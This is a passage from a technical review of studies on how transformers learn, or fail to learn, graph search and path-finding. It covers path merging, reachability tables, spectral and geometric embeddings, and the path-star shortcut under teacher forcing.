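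The procedure takes a lot of computation. A six-layer network with 128 tokens has 98,304 attention weights, and testing more node numbers and positions also adds runs. Saparov and colleagues could apply it only to their smaller networks, and they acknowledge that it would have to be more efficient to work on larger ones.

They applied the method to 2,000 graphs for each network, 100 from the naive distribution and 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19. They counted a graph as explained by path merging if an unbroken series of merges, running from the first layer to the last position in the last layer, carried every node on the path. In the network trained on the full balanced distribution, path merging explained between 92% and 99% of the graphs, depending on the lookahead. In an untrained network with random weights, it explained 5% each of the naive graphs and those with a lookahead of 1,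 and none with a longer lookahead, so the method does not find path merging in every network.

A graph can count towards these percentages even if the network gives the wrong answer. At a lookahead of 17, the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 was right in 53% of cases, hardly better than guessing between two branches, yet 87% of the graphs counted as explained. For the network trained on naive graphs, the figures at a lookahead of 5 were 26% and 88%. The merges must therefore be present in some graphs without being enough for the network to pick the right branch. Causal scrubbing would have measured how much of the network's performance the merges account for. Saparov and colleagues also left out attention operations that were neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. They acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside the merging.

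More direct evidence for doubling comes from the distances over which nodes copy. Saparov and colleagues examined 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 and recorded which nodes on the path copied from which. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, nodes mostly copied from the node one edge closer to the start in layers 1 and 2, two edges closer in layer 3, and four edges closer in layer 4. Each position thus covers one, two, four and then eight edges, as in the table above but backward. The pattern is less clear in the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, where layers 1 and 4 seem to search backward and layers 2 and 3 forward. Saparov and colleagues suspect that the direction depends on the random starting weights, but they examined only these two networks.

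Many merges also add fewer nodes than they could. Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. In the chain above, node 0 holds the nodes 0 to 4 after layer 3. A merge with node 4 completes the chain, but a merge with node 2 only extends the set to node 6. In the network trained on the full balanced distribution, between 69% and 86% of the merges were maximal. More maximal merges would have improved its training performance little, because it had more layers than its longest searches required. This also explains why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 did not get much further. Its merges reached far enough for its training graphs, so training did not favour the full doubling rule.

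### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

Saparov and colleagues then tested how the ability scales. They first increased the maximum graph size, up to about 50 nodes, while keeping the network at eight layers and a stated hidden size of 16. For each size, they trained 14 networks with different random starting weights, each on 236 million balanced examples. They counted a network as having learned the task if it got at least 99.5% of its training examples right. The share that did fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew.

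The second test used graphs of 31 nodes and networks of four widths, with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Each network was trained from four starting points. Larger networks were quicker to reach a plateau at which the error was still high. The further training they needed to leave the plateau and solve the task showed no clear relation to their size. Networks with a causal mask and rotary position embeddings, which are common in current language models, had the same difficulties.

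Saparov and colleagues also tested search with the steps written out. In one version, the prompt listed the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and the network had to predict the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but training took longer as the graphs grew. On graphs of 35 nodes, larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation per example, so the total computation was no lower.

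In the other version, called selection-inference, the network first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, and then names such a child as a separate step. Networks with four layers again had trouble with larger graphs, and at 45 nodes a larger network did not make the task easier to learn. Saparov and colleagues found that the networks selected nodes well but did poorly at naming an unvisited child, which requires only looking through the edges and checking against the visited nodes. Ma and Sojoudi had shown that two layers can perform the corresponding step of a depth-first search, so a shortage of layers can't explain this failure. That points to training as the cause.

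Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger models will probably not acquire robust search through standard training, but their evidence is limited. They tested model size on a single graph size, increased only the width, and trained four models per size, although results varied widely between runs. Their largest network had 60 million parameters, far fewer than even small current language models. Other results on scale are mixed. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that larger transformers generally needed fewer examples to master star-shaped graphs. But in *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a small transformer trained from scratch solved most graphs of depth three and rapidly lost the ability as depth or branching increased.

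The graph-size test provides even less evidence about scale, because the network stayed the same size while the task grew. Its reported width of 16 probably does not describe the full vector at each position. These networks concatenate a one-hot vector for the token with another for the position, which takes far more than 16 numbers, and an eight-layer network of width 16 would have only about 12,000 parameters. An appendix also implies that the width changed with the size of the graphs.

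### Curricula and looped networks

Saparov and colleagues write that the outcome might change with much larger models, a training curriculum that moves from easy to hard examples, or looped transformers. A later study from Saparov's group, *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026), tested the first two by further training pretrained language models to name the next step of a proof in a single forward pass. The proofs consist of sentences with invented words, and each proof corresponds to a path in a graph. Training began with small lookaheads, and the maximum lookahead rose by a fixed amount each time a model reached 98% accuracy on its latest examples.

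Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on lookaheads of up to 256 when a curriculum raised the maximum lookahead in steps of 8. When it trained on the full range from the start, its accuracy stayed at about 45%. For maximum lookaheads of 96 to 128, both methods worked, but the curriculum took 1.25 to 2.27 times less computation. With steps of 64, the model got no further than a lookahead of 128.

A lookahead of 256 in these proofs is not comparable with a lookahead of 20 in the balanced graphs, because the deepest proofs contain only two chains, one right and one wrong. They have no room for the additional nodes and edges that make balanced graphs hard to solve with shortcuts. When Huang and colleagues allowed three or four branches, the model reached lookaheads of only 72 and 64, compared with 128 for two branches and the same computation. Even so, Qwen3-0.6B has far fewer than 256 layers, so it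 cannot have followed the chain one edge per layer. It must either gain several edges at once, as merging does, or use a shortcut that the generator leaves open, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

For the effect of size, Huang and colleagues compared four models from the Pythia family, which all had the same pretraining data. They raised the lookahead by one at a time and fitted a curve that levels off,

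$$L = L_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-(C/C_0)^k}\right),$$

where $L$ is the lookahead reached, $C$ the computation spent on training, and $L_{\max}$ the ceiling that the curve approaches.

| Parameters | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9 | none (stuck at 9) |
| 410 million | 46 | 51 |
| 1.4 billion | 75 | 82 |
| 2.8 billion | 133 | 235 |

Larger models clearly got further here, so at least when a curriculum is used, the results contradict the finding that scale does not help. The fitted ceilings are less certain. A curve that levels off predicted the later stages of training better than one that keeps rising, but the largest model's ceiling is far beyond anything it reached. Factors other than size also matter, since the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B has a fitted ceiling of 324.

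Pretraining mattered at least as much. With the same computation, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a lookahead of 63 from its pretrained weights and 23 from random ones. For Qwen3-0.6B, the fitted ceiling fell from 324 to about 120 when training started from random weights. Saparov and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so their results may understate what a pretrained model can learn. If the ceilings are real, though, a weaker version of their conclusion still holds, which is that a larger model can search further within a forward pass, but not without limit.

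Looped transformers apply the same layer repeatedly, so they can take more steps without more parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a single layer can answer every reachability question about a graph in $1 + \lceil \log_2 D \rceil$ loops, where $D$ is the largest distance from any node to another it can reach. The proof uses hand-chosen weights. The eight-edge chain takes four loops, the same as the number of layers in the table above.

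In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide, for every pair of nodes in an undirected graph, whether they are connected. The model loops a simplified attention layer with no softmax or feed-forward part. Each loop multiplies three copies of the current state, which triples the distance over which the model can detect connections. They trained it with three loops on graphs of eight separate four-node paths. With six loops, the same weights correctly solved graphs of two separate 16-node paths, but they failed with fewer or more loops.

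The failure with too many loops follows from how the state develops. After $t$ loops it is

$$H_t = U + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - U\right),$$

where $P$ encodes the edges and $U$ is a matrix with the same value for every pair of nodes. If the learned number $\gamma$ were exactly 1, extra loops would only spread the information further. Training at a fixed number of loops makes it slightly smaller, because the information has not yet spread fully by then, and shrinking the incomplete part reduces the training error. Each further loop shrinks that part again until only $U$ is left, and the model reports that every node is connected to every other. Training with more loops brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that give correct answers.

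## Reachability tables and graph embeddings in place of step-by-step search

Backward chaining and the merging of reachable sets both take more layers as the goal gets further away. A network can avoid the extra layers if it stores which goals can be reached from each node. It then only has to pick a neighbour of the current node that leads to the goal. The network can store this information as a table with an entry for every pair of nodes, or as coordinates that place nodes close together when a short path joins them.

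### Two tables in a single layer

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, trained transformers on paths through one fixed directed graph, so the graph is stored in the weights. Each training sequence names the start and the goal, then gives a path between them. In testing, the network receives only a new pair of start and goal nodes and has to write a valid path.

An ideal procedure for this task needs two matrices of zeros and ones. The adjacency matrix records which node may follow which, and the reachability matrix records which nodes can reach which goals. At each step, the procedure picks a node that follows the current one and can reach the goal. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can do this if its vector length grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The feed-forward part stores the adjacency matrix, while the head attends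 to the goal and retrieves its row of the reachability matrix.

A trained network can fill these matrices only from the paths it sees. Take a graph with the edges P→Q, Q→R, R→S and P→T. Suppose that the training data contain each edge as a path of its own, and also P→Q→R and Q→R→S. The adjacency matrix is then complete (S and T have no outgoing edges):

| Current node | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
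| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues define an observed reachability matrix, in which a node gets a 1 for a goal if it came after the start on some training path to that goal. In the next table, a bracketed 1 marks a node that can reach the goal but never came after the start on a training path to it.

| Goal | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
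| Q | (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | (1) | (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T | (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gaps in P's column do no harm, because no edge leads to P. The gap at Q for goal S does. In the simplified network that Wang and colleagues analyse, the probability of each next node $k$ depends on the sum of two learned entries,

$$\Pr(k) = \mathrm{softmax}_k\left(W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k}\right),$$

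where $i$ is the current node, $t$ the goal, $W^M$ the learned adjacency matrix and $W^V$ the learned reachability matrix. With the zeros and ones above, going from P to R gives Q a score of 2 and every other node at most 1. Going from P to S gives Q, R, S and T a score of 1 each. Q and T score because they follow P, and R and S because they have led to S before. The network has seen both P→Q→R and Q→R→S, but the two tables do not single out Q.

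Gradient descent does not close this gap. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient is always positive for a pair that never occurs in the data, such as Q with goal S, so training keeps lowering that pair's entry. For a pair that does occur, the gradient turns negative once the entry is low enough, which stops the decline.

They then trained ordinary transformers with one to six layers and one to six heads on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Extra layers and heads made little difference. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew, because vectors of length 120 were too short to hold the larger tables. In the one-layer networks for 100 and 200 nodes, the head attended almost entirely to the goal, as the analysis assumes. Where nodes were reachable but this had not been observed, the entries were about as low as those for unreachable nodes.

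To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted start–goal pairs by degree, which measures how far a pair lies from the observed paths. At degree 0, an observed path to the goal passed through the start but began at another node. At degree 1, the start was not on such a path, but one of its neighbours was. At degree 2, as with P and S, only a neighbour's neighbour was, so the network must join known stretches of path. In most configurations, including six layers with six heads, accuracy was much lower at degree 2 and above.

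Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to next-token prediction, arguing that learning unobserved reachability would raise the training loss. That holds when the network adds two tables, because the entry for Q and goal S applies at every current node, including R, where Q never comes next. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) lets the output be any function of the current node and the goal, and finds that the loss does not depend on combinations absent from the training data. A more flexible network could therefore give the right answer from P to S without raising its loss, but the data would not train it to do so.

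### Predicting two nodes ahead

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next two or three nodes at once instead of only the next one. These networks also store a single graph in their weights. A transfer matrix, $W^T$, converts the scores for the next node into scores for the node after it, and training makes this matrix resemble the graph's adjacency matrix. In testing, the networks predict one node at a time.

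In the example, this can fill in Q's missing reachability entry for goal S. Suppose we add the edges U→V and V→R, and the training path U→V→R→S. R comes two steps after U on this path, and the transfer matrix connects both V and Q to R. If the network gives R too low a probability, the correction raises the reachability entries of both V and Q for goal S. It also raises the adjacency entry from U to Q, although that edge does not exist.

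Zhong and colleagues measured both effects in a simplified network on a 100-node graph, with the transfer matrix fixed to the true edges. Reachability entries averaged 0.63 where training paths had shown the relation, 0.34 where it could come only from the two-step loss, and −0.01 elsewhere. In the adjacency matrix, true edges averaged 1.90, while the false edges that the two-step loss encourages averaged 0.16. The benefit was therefore larger than the noise, but a network that must learn its own transfer matrix starts at a disadvantage.

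They therefore tried two improvements. The first, next-token injection, adds the true next node to the input of the transfer step during training, and the second replaces the transfer matrix with a small transformer. The table gives percentage accuracy on random 100-node graphs without loops. The middle column is for the two-token design used by DeepSeek.

| Degree | Next token only | Two tokens, DeepSeek design | Two tokens, injection and six-layer transfer |
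|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 94.6 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 72.6 |
| 3 | 30.8 | 31.9 | 43.8 |

The gains are largest where the network has to join paths, but it still fails on more than a quarter of the degree-2 pairs and more than half of the degree-3 pairs. Predicting three tokens raised the best degree-3 result only to 45.4%. The 63.8% for ordinary training is higher than the two tables would suggest, probably because several neighbours often lead to the goal in graphs this dense, so a guess among them can succeed.

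On 300-node graphs with vectors of length 120, plain two-token training lowered degree-2 accuracy from 56.2% to 50.1%. With vectors of length 320 it helped slightly, and adding injection raised accuracy to 65.3%, compared with 55.9% for next-token training. Blocksworld is a planning benchmark about restacking blocks, in which each arrangement is a node of a fixed graph. The best version reached 85.7% there with the largest training set, compared with 77.9% for next-token training.

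### Coordinates from the line graph

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectral Journey* that a network can also compute coordinates for a graph it has never seen. Each prompt lists the edges of a connected, undirected graph of three to ten nodes, with labels and order shuffled, and none of the test graphs appear in the training set. Two-layer transformers, but not one-layer ones, learned to write a shortest path, with 99.42% accuracy.

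The explanation uses the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and links two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. For example, the seven-node tree with branches A→B→D→E and A→C→F→G has six edges. If we ignore their direction, they form a chain in the line graph: DE, BD, AB, AC, CF, FG.

The coordinates come from the normalised Laplacian of the line graph,

$$\bar{L} = D^{-1/2}(D - A)D^{-1/2},$$

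where $A$ is the line graph's adjacency matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's number of links. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per edge of the original graph, that the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change slowly along the links, so edges near each other tend to get similar numbers. For the tree, the eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is:

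| Edge | DE | BD | AB | AC | CF | FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.447 | 0.512 | 0.195 | −0.195 | −0.512 | −0.447 |

Cohen and colleagues derive a greedy procedure from this, called Spectral Line Navigation. It compares the edges at the current node with the edges at the goal and follows the edge whose coordinates are closest to those of a goal edge. To go from A to G, it compares AB and AC with FG. The distances are 0.642 and 0.252, so it moves to C. There, CF is closer to FG than AC is, so it moves to F and then takes FG. In larger graphs, each edge may need more coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors with the next smallest eigenvalues.

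The trained networks show two signs of such a procedure. In the second layer, some heads attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the goal. After the first layer, distances between edge vectors resemble distances in the spectral coordinates. The cosine similarity between the two sets of distances peaked at 0.91 to 0.93 for networks with one, two and four heads, and at 0.83 with eight heads. Cohen and colleagues ran the greedy procedure without a neural network, and it found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases.

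That figure is weak evidence that the network works the same way, because any two methods that are right 99% of the time must agree on nearly every graph. The comparison also favours the greedy procedure, because the number of coordinates varied between graphs. One coordinate was enough for about 80% of them. For the rest, Cohen and colleagues report how many the procedure needed to succeed, which suggests that they chose the number knowing the correct path.

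Because a graph of ten nodes has up to 45 edges, Cohen and colleagues predicted that networks with vectors shorter than 45 would fail. Networks with vectors of length 32 did fail and those with length 64 succeeded, while length 32 was enough for graphs with at most 25 edges. But other methods that store every edge separately would need vectors of similar length. Spectral distances also correlate with ordinary distances between edges, so the first layer might represent ordinary distances instead. Patching the edge vectors would test whether the output depends on the spectral coordinates, but they report only correlations. How a single layer would compute these coordinates from an edge list remains unexplained.

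This network learned paths in a different order from one that climbs edge by edge. It learned two-node paths first, and then its accuracy on all longer paths improved together. The tree-climbing networks of Maltoni and Ferrara, by contrast, learned short paths before long ones.

### Grids and separate chains

When a model stores a graph in its weights, coordinates could also fill the gaps in an incomplete reachability table. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer networks to tell, given two nodes of one fixed graph, whether a path leads from the first to the second. They expected this to be easy for what they call grid graphs. In these graphs, each node has coordinates, and node $v$ is reachable from node $u$ exactly when no coordinate of $v$ is smaller than the same coordinate of $u$. On a two-dimensional grid, for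 example, a path leads from (1, 2) to (3, 2) but not from (1, 2) to (3, 1).

On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, the networks answered almost all withheld pairs correctly, and larger networks did better. On 100 nodes arranged in ten separate chains, accuracy on withheld pairs stayed near 80%. Larger networks were no more accurate, and their test loss grew. Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to the lack of a simple low-dimensional embedding for the chains. They point out that no single coordinate can represent both A→B→C and D→E→F, because it would put all six nodes in one order.

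However, two coordinates are enough to embed separate chains. If one chain has A, B and C at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and another has D, E and F at (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3), both coordinates rise along each chain, but any move between chains lowers one coordinate. The same pattern works for any number of chains, so separate chains are two-dimensional grid graphs by Roy and Saparov's definition. If dimension matters here, it must be because training finds some embeddings more easily than others.

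Another possible explanation is the amount of training data. A 10-by-10 grid has 2,925 connected pairs, while ten chains of ten nodes have only 450. When Roy and Saparov kept ten chains but made them longer, accuracy rose from about 60% at 50 nodes, with 100 connected pairs, to nearly 100% at 200 nodes, with 1,900. They attribute this rise to the additional training pairs. The networks can therefore learn separate chains if the chains are long enough. Roy and Saparov measured accuracy and loss but did not examine the embeddings, so their results do not directly show that the networks placed the grid nodes by coordinates.

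### A geometry learned from single edges

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to memorise the edges of one large star graph, whose chains all start at the root. The graph is therefore stored in the weights. For 75% of the chains, they also trained the model to name the first node after the root when given the leaf at the end. They tested it on the remaining chains, whose edges it had seen only one at a time.

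The correct answer for a chain of length $\ell$ is the node that one reaches by stepping back from the leaf $\ell - 1$ times. Usual accounts of memory in neural networks would make this very hard to learn. In those accounts, every node has an arbitrary vector $\Phi$, and a matrix $W$ stores the edges, so that the score for node $v$ after node $u$ is

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v).$$

Only neighbouring nodes score high, so the network must do the look-ups one after another. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that, with no training signal for the intermediate steps, learning this sequence should get exponentially harder as it gets longer. Yet on chains of six to ten edges, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on new chains reached up to 100%.

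They explain this by a different form of storage, which they call geometric memory:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v).$$

Here the node vectors hold the structure of the graph. If all nodes on a chain have similar vectors, the network can find the first node in one step, however long the chain is, by comparing the vectors of the root's neighbours with the leaf's. The measured vectors fit this account, since those of a first node and a leaf were more alike when both were on the same chain. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors at their starting values, the networks failed at the task.

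The same geometry appeared when they trained only on edges, with no path-finding examples. In a simpler two-layer model, the learned vectors lined up with the leading eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, similar to the spectral coordinates above. The leading eigenvectors of an adjacency matrix $A$ also dominate $A^\ell$, whose entries count the routes of $\ell$ steps between two nodes. A model that keeps mainly these directions therefore gains information about distant nodes from single edges.

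It is an open question why a transformer would favour geometric storage. The networks had enough capacity for a plain edge table, and on small graphs such a table formed within two training steps, whereas the geometry took about 100. For sparse graphs, the table takes up about the same space as the geometry, or at worst twice as much. Geometric storage can save space in a related setting. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can memorise facts about $N$ subjects with vectors whose length grows only with the logarithm of $N$, if it builds each subject's vector from the vectors of its attributes.

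These results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, whose networks did not join known paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect the results differ because Wang and colleagues trained only on paths and not on separate edges. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues included every edge as a one-step path and their next-token networks still did poorly on pairs of degree 2 and 3. Reversed edges may matter more, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on each edge in both directions and their method needed this on large graphs. Their graphs are also easier in one respect, because paths branch only at the root.

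Storing how close nodes are can cause errors, because two close nodes need not be neighbours. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) reports that transformers overtrained on a fixed graph skip to nodes several edges away as if a direct edge existed, which it calls path compression. A memory that does not clearly distinguish edges from short paths would probably produce such errors, although the finding alone does not establish that cause.

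Changing a network's activations gives stronger evidence that it uses a stored map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examines a transformer that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through Manhattan's streets, another graph stored in the weights. The transformer made legal turns 99% of the time. The paper found a highly accurate map of the streets in the transformer's activations, and changing these activations showed that it uses the map to navigate.

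### Whether a look-up counts as search

The argument that these models do not search is clearest for the one-layer network that uses the two tables. It considers no sequence of nodes before it chooses the next one, and it does the same amount of computation whether the goal is two or twenty edges away. It also fails when it has to join two stretches of path, which a search would do.

The argument for counting table lookup as search is that a complete reachability matrix contains what a backward search from every goal would find, so looking up an entry uses the result of such a search. The same is true of distances. If the estimate $h$ in A* is exact, A* expands only nodes on shortest paths, and if the graph has only one route, it follows that route straight to the goal. By this argument, greedy navigation with good coordinates is a search whose hard part has been done in advance.

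The studies differ in how the network gets information about distant connections. In Wang and colleagues' data, the training paths already contained it, and the network recorded which nodes had led where. This is a memory of solved problems and can hardly be called search. In the star graphs of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, no training example linked a test leaf to its first node, so the connection must have formed through gradient descent during training, though the forward pass still only makes a comparison. Cohen and colleagues' networks receive a new graph each time, so they have to compute any information about distant edges during the forward pass. If the paper's account is right, these networks come closest to internal search, but they would still choose each move by distance without representing the route.

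Changing a single edge would help show whether a network searches or looks up stored answers. A network that searches its stored edges should find a new route once that edge's entry in its adjacency matrix changes. In a network with a reachability table, removing an edge leaves wrong entries for every goal that was reachable only through that edge. Coordinates may be even harder to correct, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that editing one fact disturbs others when each node's position depends on many edges.

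## When training yields a shortcut instead of search

A network may have enough layers to search a graph and still not learn to do so. Training only reduces prediction error, and a simpler rule often removes most of that error before any search develops. The remaining error may then provide too weak a signal for the network to learn search.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that shows this failure clearly. It uses star graphs with $k$ chains, or arms. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, then names the centre and the goal at the end of one arm, and the network has to write out that arm. With $k = 5$ and four nodes per arm, a graph might look like this:

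40→12→83→5→61

40→27→90→33→8

40→71→14→56→2

40→9→66→48→95

40→35→3→77→20

If the goal is 2, the answer is 71, 14, 56, 2. Each node has only one predecessor, so backward chaining from the goal reaches 71 in three look-ups. Four layers are enough for this.

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. While the network learns to predict a token, its input contains the correct earlier tokens, not the ones it would have produced itself. This changes the task considerably:

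| Path so far | Node to predict | Edges leaving the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71 | 40→12, 40→27, 40→71, 40→9, 40→35 |
| 40, 71 | 14 | 71→14 |
| 40, 71, 14 | 56 | 14→56 |
| 40, 71, 14, 56 | 2 | 56→2 |

Predicting each node after the first takes only one look-up, which an induction head can do without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. A network that has learned the cheat makes no error on the last three nodes. For the first node, it can only guess among the centre's five neighbours, which gives a loss of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. When it generates a path on its own, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it is right one time in five.

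In principle, the network could still learn to search from the remaining error on the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is very hard because the network has to get several look-ups right at once. If it has to choose each of $l$ look-ups from a set $C$ of candidates, there are $|C|^l$ combinations, and a single wrong look-up makes the predicted node wrong. A nearly correct combination therefore gets no lower loss than an entirely wrong one. With ten candidates, three look-ups give 1,000 combinations, and the 18 look-ups needed for arms of 19 nodes give $10^{18}$.

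The argument depends on the network choosing each operation independently. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a network biased toward repeating one operation would have only $|C|$ options to try, and that parallel methods such as those of Sanford and colleagues might avoid the problem.

### What the experiments found

Three models were trained on 200,000 graphs whose node labels came from a pool of 100. They were a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large (a pretrained transformer with 36 layers) and Mamba (a recurrent network). The test graphs had the same shape but new labels and a new edge order. On graphs with five arms, the models wrote the correct path 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2% of the time, about the 20% expected from guessing. The models trained from scratch did no better after up to 500 passes through the data.

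To check that the models had learned the cheat, the researchers gave each one a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. The models followed that arm to its end in 96 to 100% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with 20 arms, which the models had trouble fitting even in training. When the researchers gave the small transformer the correct first node in a separate test, it made few mistakes even on very long arms, so the error arises at the first step and doesn't accumulate along the path.

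The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 Large under four kinds of training.

| Training target | 2 arms of 4 nodes | 2 arms of 19 | 5 arms of 4 | 10 arms of 4 | 20 arms of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path from centre to goal | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Path from centre to goal, true nodes hidden | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
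| Path from goal to centre | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Writing the path backward makes the task easy, as it did for Maltoni and Ferrara's network on trees. But the network then carries out the search in the text it writes, so its success doesn't show that it can find the first node within one forward pass.

Training on the first node alone made no difference, which rules out the explanation that learning the easy later nodes interfered with learning the hard first one. According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, the later nodes could have taught the network the intermediate look-ups, but teacher forcing lets it predict those nodes without learning the look-ups.

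Hiding the true nodes tests this idea. In this version, called teacherless training, the input contains the same dummy token at every position of the path, so the network has to predict all the nodes from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then learned to solve most of the graphs, including 98.8% of those with two arms of nine nodes. During training it became accurate on later nodes before earlier ones. Finding the node before the goal takes only one look-up, and once the network can do that, finding the node before it takes just one more. But without the true nodes, the task is often too hard to learn. The small transformer solved only the graphs with two arms of four nodes, and Mamba solved none.

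### Changing what the network has to predict

Later studies looked for training objectives that keep the useful signal from later nodes without making the task this hard. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the failure to the fixed order of prediction. A model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" may be unable to name the capital when given the country. The probability of a pair of tokens can be written in two ways,

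$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2),$$

but left-to-right training only fits the first version. Nothing in it teaches the model to predict $x_1$ from $x_2$. In the path-star task, this means that the network never practises predicting 71 from 14.

Their alternative hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trains the network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. If 71 is hidden but 14 is visible, one backward look-up is enough, and if both are hidden, the network needs two or more. The examples range from easy to hard, which may be why the method works here. On star graphs with two arms, the network solved 100% of the test cases, compared with 50% for next-token training.

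Adding reversed copies of the training sequences didn't help, and accuracy stayed at 49%. Backward paths succeeded in the table above, but there the graph still came first and the network also wrote the path backward in testing. A completely reversed sequence puts the path before the edges, so the network has to predict the path before it has seen the graph. Training with random hiding also makes the objective harder. On a set of invented biographies, Kitouni and colleagues found that backward recall was still improving long after forward recall had reached 100%.

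In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) keep next-token prediction but change the training text. In half of the examples, they insert one or more later nodes of the path directly after the centre, between two special markers. In the example graph, the sequence could be 40, then 56 between the markers, then 71, 14, 56, 2. They never insert the first node or the goal. Node 56 is one look-up from the goal and 71 is two look-ups from 56, so the insertion divides one hard prediction into two easier ones.

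The table shows percentage accuracy for three pretrained models after further training on 200,000 graphs. In testing, the models wrote the path without first writing a subgoal.

| Model | Training text | 2 arms of 4 nodes | 5 arms of 4 | 20 arms of 4 | 2 arms of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Ordinary | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| | With subgoals | 100 | 100 | 87 | 53 |
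| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Ordinary | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| | With subgoals | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| | With subgoals | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even when they wrote no subgoal, the models found the right arm on most of the graphs, so training with subgoals had changed what they computed before writing the first node. On the longer arms, the 1-billion-parameter model scored only 50% without a subgoal but 91% when it first wrote its own, which means it did part of the search in its written output. Thankaraj and colleagues got their best results on these longer arms when the number and position of the inserted nodes varied between examples. They suspect that the variation acts as regularisation, but they did not test this.

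Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, leave the training text unchanged and add a second prediction task. Let $h_t$ be the vector that the last layer produces at position $t$. A small feed-forward network $f$ receives this vector and the true next token, and has to predict the vector at the next position:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

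The training error includes the difference between $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ and the actual $h_{t+1}$, and the difference between the next-token probabilities computed from each. Feeding each prediction back into $f$ extends the training error to several steps. After training, $f$ is no longer needed to write the answer.

This makes the cheat less useful, because $f$ has no access to the edge list. It can predict what follows 71 only if the vector at the centre already contains the edge 71→14. To predict several steps, it needs that vector to contain the whole arm. The objective doesn't strictly require the network to choose the right arm, since a vector containing all five arms would also work, but storing only the right arm takes less space.

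With the original 200,000 graphs and 100 labels, Teoh and colleagues report close to 100% accuracy on three types of graph: two arms of nine nodes, five arms of four, and seven arms of six. An earlier method, the Belief State Transformer, solved the first two types but began to fail on the seven-armed graphs.

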